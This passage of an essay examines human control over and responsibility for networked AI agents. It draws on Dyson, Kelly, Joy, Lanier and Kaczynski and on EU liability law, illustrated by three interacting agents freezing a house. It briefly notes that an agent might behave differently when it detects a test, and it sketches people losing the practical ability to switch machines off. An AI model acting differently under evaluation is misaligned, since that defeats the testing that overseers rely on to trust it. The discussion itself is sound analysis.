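The figure from trials holds only if the trials resemble real use. An agent might behave differently when it detects a test, or when it meets other companies' agents that the test didn't include. Nobody can run 3,000 independent trials on the whole Internet, because there is only one. Dyson's pessimism is much better supported for the network as a whole than for the systems inside it.

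### Letting go, giving up and owning up

Kelly, who thought people would benefit from letting go of control, wanted to guide such systems without commanding them. In *Out of Control*, he argues that the brilliant engineers of the Renaissance invented no self-regulating machines beyond those known to the ancient Greeks because they could not bear to let go of what they had made. He prefers Lao Tzu's advice that intelligent control "exerts influence without appearing to do so", and concludes that people can have intelligent control only by giving machines freedom.

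Kelly gives up prediction and command in order to keep steering. This is reasonable for a system too large to direct in detail, and a good gardener does much the same. But hidden steering makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for the result. If a company quietly changed what a traffic map recommends to each driver, it would meet Lao Tzu's standard of influence that doesn't appear, and no driver would know whom to blame for a jam.

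Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop some of the work. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and thought that runaway copying there could at worst disable a machine or a network, but that in the physical world it could do far more damage.

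His remedy was relinquishment, or limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was followed by international treaties in 1972 and 1993. He recognised that checking compliance would be difficult because the technologies were mostly commercial, and that inspections would threaten privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of conduct and to report violations even at personal cost.

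Relinquishment suits a dangerous project that people can identify. It is hard to apply to Dyson's network, because each part is useful by itself and no single laboratory is building the whole. Joy recognized this difficulty when he wrote that small, individually sensible advances can add up to great power and great danger, but he didn't explain which of them someone should refuse to make.

Joy also reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about how people might lose the ability to stop machines. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Nobody has to hand over power deliberately, and the off switch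 may still work, but people depend on the machines too much to use it. This is a greater threat to control than anything in Dyson's three laws, because it could happen even if people understood how the machines work.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacks what he calls cybernetic totalism, a set of beliefs that includes the idea that people are no more than patterns of information. He objects to calling software intelligent because he thinks it makes people put up with bad software. He gives the example of credit scores, arguing that Americans borrowed money they did not need because a very simple program would then rate them more highly, and that this foolish behavior made the program seem smart.

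Lanier believed that "individual people who do specific things" would be responsible for whatever happened, and that treating technology as autonomous was the same as abdicating human responsibility. When a bank turns down a loan, saying "the computer decided" leaves out the people who wrote the scoring rule, bought it and chose to follow it.

Lanier doubted that computers would become virtuoso engineers, because software had improved so little in half a century. That doubt now looks wrong, because teams of AI agents have since written complete computer-checked proofs that ran to millions of lines. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that forecast, and it applies even more strongly to capable software, since people will be more willing to accept its decisions without asking who is behind them.

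### Dyson's answer to Lanier

Dyson replied to Lanier in Edge's discussion of the essay, and McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes most of the reply. Dyson accepted that software was bad but welcomed this, and he ended by praising sloppy instructions. He wrote that "lousy code" was bringing the digital universe to life, and that without it people would be stuck in a lifeless, programmed world. In his view, crashing programs and ancient subroutines were pushing computing towards the kind of addressing that molecules use, where parts find each other by matching shapes and small faults do little harm.

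Dyson supported his argument with von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. He claimed that lousy code on reliable hardware gives the same results as reliable code on lousy hardware. This is wrong in an important way. Worn-out components usually fail independently, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy, so no vote among the copies can correct it.

Nor does bad code turn into tolerant code without help, since Ray had to design Tierra's addressing himself.

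Dyson's reply also avoids Lanier's main point. Even if sloppy programming brings something to life, people wrote the sloppy programs and companies sold them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose answer McCarty also quotes, took Lanier's essay more seriously as a warning. He asked whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared that it might succeed. He suggested that the best reading combined the two, so that the totalists are wrong, but anyone who takes them seriously may create something else that is evil.

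Lanier's formula, "individual people who do specific things", fits a programmer who writes an unfair credit rule. It is harder to apply when many people each do something harmless and the combination causes harm.

### A frozen house

Suppose two AI agents affect Clara's heat pump. Her electricity supplier's agent offers customers money to switch off their heating for an hour when demand is high. Her home agent, from another company, accepts any offer that saves money and lasts no more than an hour, since no house gets dangerously cold in that time. The heat pump, from a third company, has a controller that waits half an hour before restarting it, to protect the motor.

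One freezing night, the supplier's agent makes a new offer every 90 minutes, intended to leave the house half an hour of heating between cuts. The controller spends that half hour waiting, and the next cut begins just as it is about to restart. The heating stays off all night, the pipes burst, and the flood causes 12,000 euros of damage.

Nobody designed this result. Any engineer with all three sets of rules could have predicted it by adding 60 minutes and 30 minutes, but no engineer had all three. Any of the companies could have prevented it with one extra rule, such as a minimum temperature, and Clara could have stopped it if she had been awake. The only kind of control in doubt is responsibility, meaning who should answer for the result.

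In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. Because so many people contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Each can truthfully reply that the result did not depend on them alone, or that they did not know what the others were doing. The three companies could all say this to Clara. But people made many decisions in her case. For example, someone decided that the home agent would check how long each cut lasted and not how cold the house was.

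In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different difficulty, the responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for faults in the design and the operator for misuse. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither may be able to predict or prevent what it does, and it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

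Clara's case would come closer to this if no engineer had written a rule about long runs of offers and the home agent had taught itself to accept them. Even then, the company would have known that it was selling an agent whose later behaviour it could not predict. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict exactly what it will do either, and that is a reason to hold the keeper responsible. The gap is narrower than Matthias suggests, because it may be fair to make the company pay for the damage even if it would be unfair to blame the company as if it had planned it.

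Under Hobbes's rule, an author owns what an actor does with the author's authority, so each company would be answerable for its own agent. The three agents together would have no author, because nobody authorised them as a group.

### Whom European law names

Modern law handles the problem similarly, by assigning duties to a named party. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider. This is the person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Organisations that use a system in their work, called deployers, have fewer duties.

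The Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to make it possible for people to oversee them. The overseers have to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves strangely, and be able to override its decisions and stop it. These duties will not apply before December 2027. They require partial understanding along with the power to steer and stop, which is much closer to Ashby's view than to Dyson's. However, they apply to one system at a time. Clara's supplier and the makers of her home agent and heat pump may each be a provider, but the combination of their systems has no provider because no one sold it.

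The Act mainly aims to prevent harm, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defects even if they were not careless, so a company may have to answer for a product whose behavior it could not predict. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from its importer or another representative instead.

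If Clara bought the home agent and the heat pump in 2027, her claim might go like this:

1. She must show that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.
2. In judging this, a court takes into account the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. A home agent exists to manage heating, so its maker should have foreseen that heat pumps pause before restarting.
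3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and Clara shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it. The company can still try to rebut the presumption.
4. If the makers of the home agent and the heat pump are both liable, she can recover the full 12,000 euros from either. That company can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.
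5. The supplier's part in the damage does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes her.

Clara would have a good chance against the maker of the home agent. Her claim against the supplier is less certain because the supplier may never have put its agent on the market as a product, so she might need to rely on her contract or prove carelessness. But she doesn't have to work out how much of the flood each company caused. The law solves the problem of many hands for her by letting her claim the whole loss from one liable company and leaving the companies to divide it among themselves.

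But if all three products were as safe as anyone could expect, and nobody could have foreseen the combination, there may be no defect and so no compensation under the directive. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. If selling agents kept prices high by watching each other, their customers would have to rely on competition law or some other rule. Some proposed market rules would tie every agent to a legal owner, which would make the parties easier to find but wouldn't make a product defective.

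Liability also works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company with 10 million euros has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is 100 million euros, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is at most 100,000 euros and it has little financial reason to be careful enough. In a footnote, Joy cites a related argument by David Forrest that if nanotechnology developers had to bear the full cost of the risk to all life on Earth, they should never start. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which did not comfort him.

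The hardest case for the law is the one closest to Dyson's thesis, a program that copies itself and changes without its maker's involvement. In *CODE*, Dyson and Brockman discuss the logician John Myhill's idea that a single program could produce an endless series of varied descendants. Brockman asked who would own the tape that carried such a program, and Dyson replied, "Good question." Under the directive, the original manufacturer could argue that the defect arose after it sold the program and was outside its control. An injured person would then have to argue that the program's ability to copy itself and change was the defect.
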